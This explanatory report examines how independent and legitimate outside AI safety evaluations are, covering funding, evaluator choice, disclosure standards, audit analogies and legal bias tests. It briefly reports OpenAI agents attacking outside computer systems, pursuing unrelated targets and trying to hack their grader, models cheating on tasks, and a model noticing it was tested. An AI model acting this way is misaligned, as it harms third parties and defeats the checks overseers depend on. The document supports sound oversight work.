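# Independence and legitimacy of third-party AI safety evaluations: panel composition, observer access and defence rights

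## What makes an outside evaluation of AI safety independent and legitimate?

A third-party evaluation of AI safety is an assessment of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. The companies at issue are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of these models comes from the developers' own documents. A release often comes with a system card, which describes the developer's tests and the risks it found. Some developers also publish a risk report, which gives their own argument about how dangerous their models are and why the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators check these accounts, but the developer usually picks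 the evaluator, decides what it may see and influences what gets published.

### What evaluators examine

Some evaluators test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. Others test how it behaves, including whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Evaluators may also examine the company's safeguards, meaning the model's refusals and filters and the staff procedures behind them. Sometimes they reconstruct an incident, as the nonprofit METR did in August 2026 after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems.

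UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British government testing institute's methods, which vary in how much work they take. The least laborious is an automated question set, in which software grades the model's answers against a rubric written by subject experts. In an agent test, the evaluator gives the model tools and a long task. A common form is "capture the flag", in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists interact with the model and try to get it to produce something dangerous. An uplift study compares people who do a task with the AI's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute estimated that a light automated round would take a few days and the deepest work several weeks. It also thought the science was too young for any result to certify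 that a model is safe.

The institute wrote that before February 2025, but evaluators were still cautious in autumn 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results are hard to apply outside the test. He did think testing had established that current systems that cheat on a task do not seem to be pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. Models can also notice that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers in 2025 that it thought they were testing it, and according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* it showed signs of finding the situation unnatural in about 13% of automated scenarios.

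### Who does the examining

A developer's own staff do the basic evaluation work in two stages, first measuring a model's dangerous abilities and then judging whether the safeguards are enough, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum, which is the developers' own association, treats outside assessment as a complement to this internal work, useful "where appropriate" to confirm a claim or to bring in expertise and a separate method.

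In a commissioned evaluation, the developer invites an outside organisation, agrees terms with it and grants it access, often shortly before a release. The arrangement is closest when the evaluator is embedded, meaning an outsider works inside the developer with almost the same access as an employee.

Academics and civil society groups can run a fully outside evaluation without the developer's invitation by testing whatever the public can use. They have no obligations to the developer, but they see only the finished product and lack legal protection. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbors" for these evaluators, meaning legal and technical protections like those software security researchers already have.

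An audit is narrower than an evaluation. It uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, which a model evaluation does not require.

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, by the estimate that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. The main ones are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a California nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. It takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, by its own account in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.
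- Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and took part in the 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose work includes an evaluation concerned with mental health.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.
- Britain has the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which had recently put out draft best practices for automated benchmark tests when NIST (2026) described its work.
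- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how outsiders should audit frontier developers.
- The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group of evaluators. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs it.

### Competence, independence and legitimacy

An evaluator can be good at the work without being free of the company, and can be both without anyone trusting the result.

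Competence is the ability to get the right answer. Suppose an evaluator with no tie to any developer runs an automated biology quiz, sees a low score and declares the model harmless. The evaluator is fully independent, but its conclusion is nearly worthless because, as UK AISI cautions, automated tests alone cannot support strong claims.

Independence in fact means that the evaluated party does not influence the evaluator's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would see no good reason to suspect such influence. Accenture is an example of how an evaluator might have the first without the second. Faculty's evaluators at Anthropic may well judge with complete freedom, and nobody has produced evidence that they do not. But Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the potential conflict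 in either company's press release. Rules about independence mostly deal with ownership, contracts and job histories because outsiders can observe these, but can rarely observe influence itself.

An evaluation is legitimate when the people it affects accept the process as fair, including those who dislike the result. METR has had trouble gaining this acceptance even though it refuses company money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that other Trump administration officials distrusted the likely reviewers as a group because of their ideological leanings. Many reviewers have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour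 slower AI development. Even a correct finding from such a group could fail to persuade the people who have to act on it.

Independence and expertise can conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A panel whose members had no such contact might not know enough to do the job.

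Two rules of fair procedure, far older than computing, bear on all this. Nobody judges their own cause, and both sides are heard.

The objection to self-testing is that no one should judge their own case. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded much the same about his company's system cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) seized on that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Hiring an outsider only partly solves the problem, because a company that picks its examiner and also holds editorial control, the power to decide what the report says and whether it appears, is still close to grading itself.

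The right to be heard protects the developer from evaluators' mistakes. Its simplest form is a right of response, which lets the developer see the criticism and answer it before or alongside publication. Fuller defence rights add notice, access to the evidence, legal counsel and a means of challenge. None of these rights lets the developer rewrite the finding. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, is a more awkward case because it can protect a trade secret or hide something embarrassing. Some procedures also admit observers, who may watch an evaluation but take no part in the judgement.

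The right to be heard in a criminal court protects a weak party from a strong one, but an AI company under evaluation is usually the stronger party. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Copying courtroom procedure unchanged could therefore protect the side that needs it least.

### How the matter became urgent in September 2026

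Early outside testing depended on the developers' goodwill. METR's team tested GPT-4 and an early Claude while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, and some people took this for auditing. METR said that it had not audited either model, and that these were informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release. The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen tasks), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but had none at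 that point.

Over two and a half weeks in September 2026, the companies changed what they were offering outside evaluators. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, he wrote, and the OpenAI agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. In the first of his plan's three steps, each developer would give embedded evaluators "such as METR" lasting, employee-like access, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The other two steps, coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide, depended on somebody being able to verify what each company was doing. Amodei's precedent was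 banking, where government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank does not choose its supervisor.

Anthropic committed immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit xAI, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed working through, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty as its partner. By mid-October, METR had staff inside the company as well, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

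On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The accord was a real shift for the administration, since Trump had called doomsday fears "a hoax", but it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties or supervising agency and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test.

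Deadlines followed on 3 December, when each signatory agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This order is odd because an audit needs a standard, and these auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

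### The Evaluator Forum's letter and AEF-1

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want every frontier developer to embed evaluators, on five conditions:

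1. The evaluators are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make public where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
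3. The evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The developer keeps non-disclosure agreements narrow and lets evaluators speak directly to its board. It may redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on whatever they report.
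5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including the same data, tools and rooms and private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties may stay closed.

The condition on independence appears to exclude the kind of other work Accenture does for Anthropic, unless that work is not "significant". The signatories set no threshold for significance, so it is impossible to tell from the letter whether Accenture meets the condition.

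They offer AEF-1, the Forum's standard of "minimum operating conditions", as an example of more exact terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it. An evaluator answers a list of questions about its working conditions and conflicts of interest, and readers can compare the answers with the standard. Time is one of the conditions, and under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five for its Astra model, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Using the standard made the shortage of time public, though it didn't get SecureBio more of it.

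Disclosure helps only if evaluators are asked the right questions, and the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that they are not. He objects that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that ties of family and friendship are treated leniently, and that donors to evaluators may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company it examines, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps in the wording with an invented case, not a real evaluation that was too lenient. There is firmer support for his point that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, which AEF-1 does not remedy. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives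 it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

The signatories admit that their list is "not comprehensive", and the omissions are large. The developer still chooses its evaluators. No one is assigned to decide whether a redaction was proper or a testing method "reasonable", and the list states no consequence for a developer that breaks a condition. It also doesn't say where the guaranteed funding would come from. Staff of METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI are among the signatories, so evaluators helped to set the terms for their own trade, which is in slight tension with the rule against judging one's own cause. None of the five conditions gives the developer a right to be heard before a finding is published, and the redaction process covers only secrets, so the developer can't use it to correct mistakes.

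## Does it matter who pays and chooses the evaluator?

The Evaluator Forum's letter leaves open who should fund evaluators and who should choose them. Developers now largely decide both. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers' own staff ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than chance would produce.

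These figures include only disclosed information. Developers decide which tests to cite in a system card, and an evaluator that doesn't disclose a funder will look more independent than it is. The 68% doesn't measure effort, because a quick question set and a three-week investigation each count as one evaluation. The study also maps who funds whom but doesn't test whether evaluators go easier on their funders.

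### What evaluators live on

METR comes closest to cutting the financial tie. It is funded by donations, and its *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. The rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said it would accept money from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

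Money is no longer METR's main problem. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's *Updates* reports that by 14 August 2026 it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its named donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office brings in a little more.

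METR still needs access to developers' models. The companies give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for, and several also allow this for research unrelated to any evaluation. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw the tokens and deny METR access to its next unreleased model without affecting METR's income.

Apollo Research charges its clients fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), on the view that evaluators should be paid as well as they would be in larger, established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules make it hard for a developer to pay for a particular result, but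 Apollo still has a reason to want another contract.

The British and American government institutes are publicly funded, so no developer can cut their budgets. But they depend on politicians for funding and on developers for access, because pre-release testing is voluntary, according to the charity Founders Pledge.

Donations can also come almost entirely from one source. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, lists the larger gifts it has received. Gifts with a stated amount since 2022 total roughly $50 million, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient by far the biggest funder in AI safety. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

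### The FrontierMath case

Epoch also works for companies whose models it measures, and one of these jobs led to the field's best-known case of undisclosed funding. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know who was paying.

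In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had verbally promised Epoch not to train on the problems, and Epoch planned to check results on a set OpenAI had not seen.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the promise. But until the acknowledgement, people who read the o3 score in December had no way to know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers. Epoch AI now names OpenAI as a client for the benchmark's development and for a 2026 audit of its data, and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

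### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors' reports depend on who chooses and pays them comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to get an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

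The system had decent safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

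Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different at the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random within each region. These 233 plants followed new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

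1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. This covered the average cost of an audit with a small margin. The researchers had raised the money in the pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would check.
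4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

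Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%. Auditors still understated pollution on average, but by nearly 70% less. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

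The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and remained over the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

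The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes made the difference, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But it began everywhere at the same time, so something else could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. For instance, a higher fee without rechecks would leave plants free to pay auditors on the side.

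### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

In a commissioned AI evaluation, the examined party chooses the examiner, often pays it, and receives its report. The economists blamed this same arrangement for the false readings. SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model are also roughly comparable to the audit that was too cheap to be real.

The Gujarat remedy, however, relied on conditions that AI evaluation lacks. A second visit to a chimney can expose a false reading because anyone with the right equipment can measure the concentration of particles. The closest AI equivalent is replication testing, in which a second team reruns an evaluation with the same prompts and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this for surprising or safety-critical results, but warns that models answer differently from run to run and can react to small changes in a prompt. Two honest evaluators can therefore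 get different results. A bonus for matching the second evaluator's result might only encourage evaluators to use the same methods.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. AI has no such surplus of evaluators, and a group that specializes in biology can't simply take over a test for deception.

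The consequences of a bad report also differed. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten in the year before the study, so an accurate report could lead to a factory being shut down. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model after a bad evaluation. The examined party's control over access also wasn't an issue in the experiment, because measuring a plant's pollution took about a day each season. An AI evaluator may need weeks of cooperation from the developer's engineers, who can be slow or unhelpful without openly refusing anything.

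Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and the 80% reduction they found in Gujarat should not be expected in AI. The study is still strong evidence that the same auditors will report differently when their incentives change.

### Company accounts and credit ratings

The United States adopted its current financial audit rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, destroying thousands of jobs and pensions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

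The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the hiring, pay and oversight of the auditor away from a listed company's managers and gave them to a committee of independent directors. It also barred audit firms from selling many consulting and other services to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to another partner after five years, though the audit firm may stay. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had argued for rotating the whole firm, but Congress did not require this, although Britain does for listed companies.

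These rules would be easy to copy in AI. The White House accord already has an independent board committee receive the auditor's reports, and that committee could also hire the auditor. A ban on side business would force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting Anthropic's products. Rotation is harder to judge. It keeps an embedded evaluator from growing too close to the company, but it also removes someone who has learned how the company's systems work, and the field has few replacements. Under Gujarat's three-year limit, plants still chose the next auditor, and false reporting was widespread.

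Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company still pays its auditor, and the reforms did not end bad audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a report by the US audit regulator of deficiencies in 40% of audits for 2022. That figure is weak evidence about independence, because deficiencies result from haste and incompetence as well as from deference to clients.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a bank that failed to get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages ended up with top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market fell.

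That story alone doesn't distinguish leniency from ordinary misjudgement, since many people with no fee at stake also misread the housing market. Two 2011 studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues come closer to separating the two. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side. Differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

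In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so an agency could collect its fee even if the client disliked the rating. A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect the fee for the current evaluation, but it would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time, or from trying several and announcing only the one it liked. Publishing every engagement, including abandoned ones, would at least let outsiders see this.

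### When candour pays

These rules change an evaluator's incentive to report a finding its client will dislike. Suppose reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by p, and the client's future work or access is worth V. The expected loss from reporting is then p × V. If a false report would be caught with probability q and the penalty is S, the expected penalty is q × S. An evaluator that cared only about its own gain would benefit from reporting honestly only if p × V is less than q × S.

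For a hypothetical evaluator with p = 0.5 and V = $5 million, candour costs $2.5 million on average. If the chance of getting caught is 0.1, the penalty must exceed $25 million for honesty to be more profitable. Few small evaluators could pay that, so in practice the largest possible penalty is losing the business.

| Illustrative change | p | V | q | S must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | $5 million | 0.1 | $25 million |
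| An outside body assigns the evaluator | 0.1 | $5 million | 0.1 | $5 million |
| The evaluator may sell the client nothing else | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.1 | $10 million |
| Rechecks double the chance of getting caught | 0.5 | $5 million | 0.2 | $12.5 million |
| Assignment and rechecks together | 0.1 | $5 million | 0.2 | $2.5 million |

An evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, has no payments to lose by displeasing the developer, but it can still lose access, so part of V remains. Fines, legal liability and the loss of a licence all raise S, the penalty for being caught. The weak point for AI evaluations is q, the chance of being caught. When a Gujarat auditor reported a pollution reading of 140 instead of the true 200, a second measurement could show that the report was false. An AI evaluator can be lenient without saying anything false, by choosing an easier test, stopping early or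 describing a worrying result in mild language. Rechecks will miss much of this unless the evaluator has committed to its methods in advance.

The calculation also assumes that leniency is a deliberate choice. Some psychologists think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try, and a fine would do little to prevent such bias. Still, the audit firms in Gujarat changed their reports when their incentives changed, so much of the bias there must have been within their control.

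Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that frightening results about a model's abilities attract press coverage, and that developers can benefit because a dangerous ability is also an impressive one. For this kind of finding, p might be close to zero or negative. A developer is more likely to resent a report that its safeguards are weak or that its staff ignored a warning, so the choice of evaluator matters most when the company itself is under examination.

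### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform is a common fund that developers pay into and that chooses the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, this was about $10 million to $50 million per leading company, which they compare with what large American companies pay their auditors. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund.

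That plan relies heavily on the developers' goodwill, since they could set the contribution low or leave after a bad year. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million for the Board's first six years into an irrevocable trust, so it can't withdraw that money over an unwelcome ruling. But the Board depends on Meta for later funding.

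Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to pay into a fund that neither they nor the evaluators control. Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject unqualified bids before comparing prices, then choose among the rest by rotation or competition. The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto. Chowdhury runs an evaluation group, so she has a stake in how this market works, though the plan would also stop groups like hers from courting clients.

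Developers have a reasonable objection to losing the choice of evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and its members want to bring them in when and where testing will be most useful. A random draw could send a biology group to examine a company's computer security, or give an organisation with poor security access to an unreleased model. Kalkar and colleagues propose matching evaluators to the task first, and letting a company object to a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but not request a friendlier evaluator. This addresses the concern about competence, but the committee still has no choice when only one group is qualified.

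 That shortage is a reason to spend part of the fund on training new evaluators, which Kalkar and colleagues also propose.

The party that pays for an evaluation can also be different from the one that chooses the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. When the regulator makes the appointment, the firm has little influence over the reviewer despite paying. Illinois leaves the choice to the developer, since its new law requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an audit, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

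A pooled fund cannot by itself guarantee evaluators access to a developer. If the company can still refuse access, or limit it to four days, an evaluator with a guaranteed fee has the same reason to stay friendly with the company that METR has now. Developers would also have to be required to admit any evaluator the fund sends.

### Philanthropy and public money

One advantage of donations is that they are already available. Koivula and Tlaie called them unpredictable and insufficient in July 2025. METR's $71 million in donations has since weakened the claim that they are insufficient, at least for METR, but smaller evaluators can't assume that donors will be as generous to them.

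Donors have their own interests. Leicht objects that the same sources fund evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect asking for more work for their sister organisations. He proposes turning evaluators into ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, hired by government institutes or civil society groups. This would separate testing from campaigning, but the businesses would have to please whoever hired them. Widening the range of donors and disclosing any stakes they hold in AI companies would reduce the problem while keeping donor funding.

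Government funding means that evaluators don't have to depend on clients or donors for money. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes several ways to use it, including tests that officials develop themselves, joint work with contractors and grants to outside groups. But governments have their own stake in AI. A ministry that wants investment, or a military that wants the model, may not welcome an alarming report, and a new administration can change a publicly funded institute's priorities or cut its budget.

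Mixing funding sources spreads this risk. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps the committees that review its research separate from its sponsors. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency makes the decision. In both arrangements, the industry pays part of the cost, but no single company chooses its evaluator.

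### Insurers

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of evaluators that developers select and pay. The insurer would then be the examiner, and if it underestimated a developer's risks, it might have to pay claims with its own capital. That loss would serve as the penalty for leniency in the calculation above, without a regulator having to prove that anybody filed a false report.

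Koivula and Tlaie see insurance as a way to support independent evaluation, with insurers charging lower premiums to developers that pass a credible evaluation. Their model comes from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. In response, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices.

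They also concede that AI is harder to insure because its worst risks are global. An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit or at its own bankruptcy, so harm beyond that point gives it no further reason to be strict. It also has little reason to look for harms that nobody could sue over, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want stronger liability laws first. Insurers may not want the business either. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that they were retreating from AI cover as the risk of multibillion-dollar claims grew.

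## Who should sit on the panel, and who should be excluded?

An evaluator can refuse all funding from a developer and still appoint a panellist who owns the developer's shares. Funding rules bind organisations, but individual panellists have investments, friendships, past jobs and opinions that could bias them. Judges can have the same ties and opinions, and English courts have spent well over a century working out which ones should disqualify a judge from a case.

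### Two legal tests for bias

Some ties disqualify a judge automatically. In *Dimes v Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside decisions of the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he held shares in the canal company that had won. His direct interest in the result was enough to disqualify him, although nobody thought the shares had swayed him.

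The Pinochet case extended this rule from money to causes. In November 1998 five law lords decided by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest and extradition. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against him. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, who had voted with the majority, was an unpaid director of a charity that Amnesty controlled. The Lords cancelled the ruling and gave their reasons in January 1999. They held that a judge who helps run an organisation that promotes the same cause as one of the parties is judging his own cause, even if he has nothing to gain. A fresh panel of seven reheard the case and also ruled against Pinochet, on narrower grounds.

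For other ties, the courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The House of Lords settled the wording of this test in *Porter v Magill* (2001), where the person accused of bias was an auditor, John Magill. He had examined Westminster City Council's accounts and concluded that its leader, Shirley Porter, and others had sold council homes in marginal wards to win votes. Magill announced his provisional findings at a press conference, and Porter objected that he had already made up his mind. Lord Hope thought the press conference was a mistake, but concluded that the observer would not see a real possibility of bias.

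Porter did not have to prove that Magill was biased, or even probably biased. But the imagined observer knows how the procedure works and doesn't treat every link as sinister. In *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), a Palestinian asylum seeker objected to a Scottish judge because she belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had published fiercely anti-Palestinian articles. The Lords let the judge's decision stand, since membership alone did not mean that she shared those views. The law therefore treats running a campaigning organisation quite differently from merely belonging to one.

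### Rules for inquiries and arbitrators

British public inquiries have a similar rule. Under section 9 of the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister may not appoint a panel member who has a direct interest in the subject or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably think that the appointment affected the panel's impartiality. The minister must also consider whether the panel as a whole has enough expertise and, if it has several members, enough balance. The Act also allows an inquiry to use experts as assessors, who help the panel but do not take part in its decisions.

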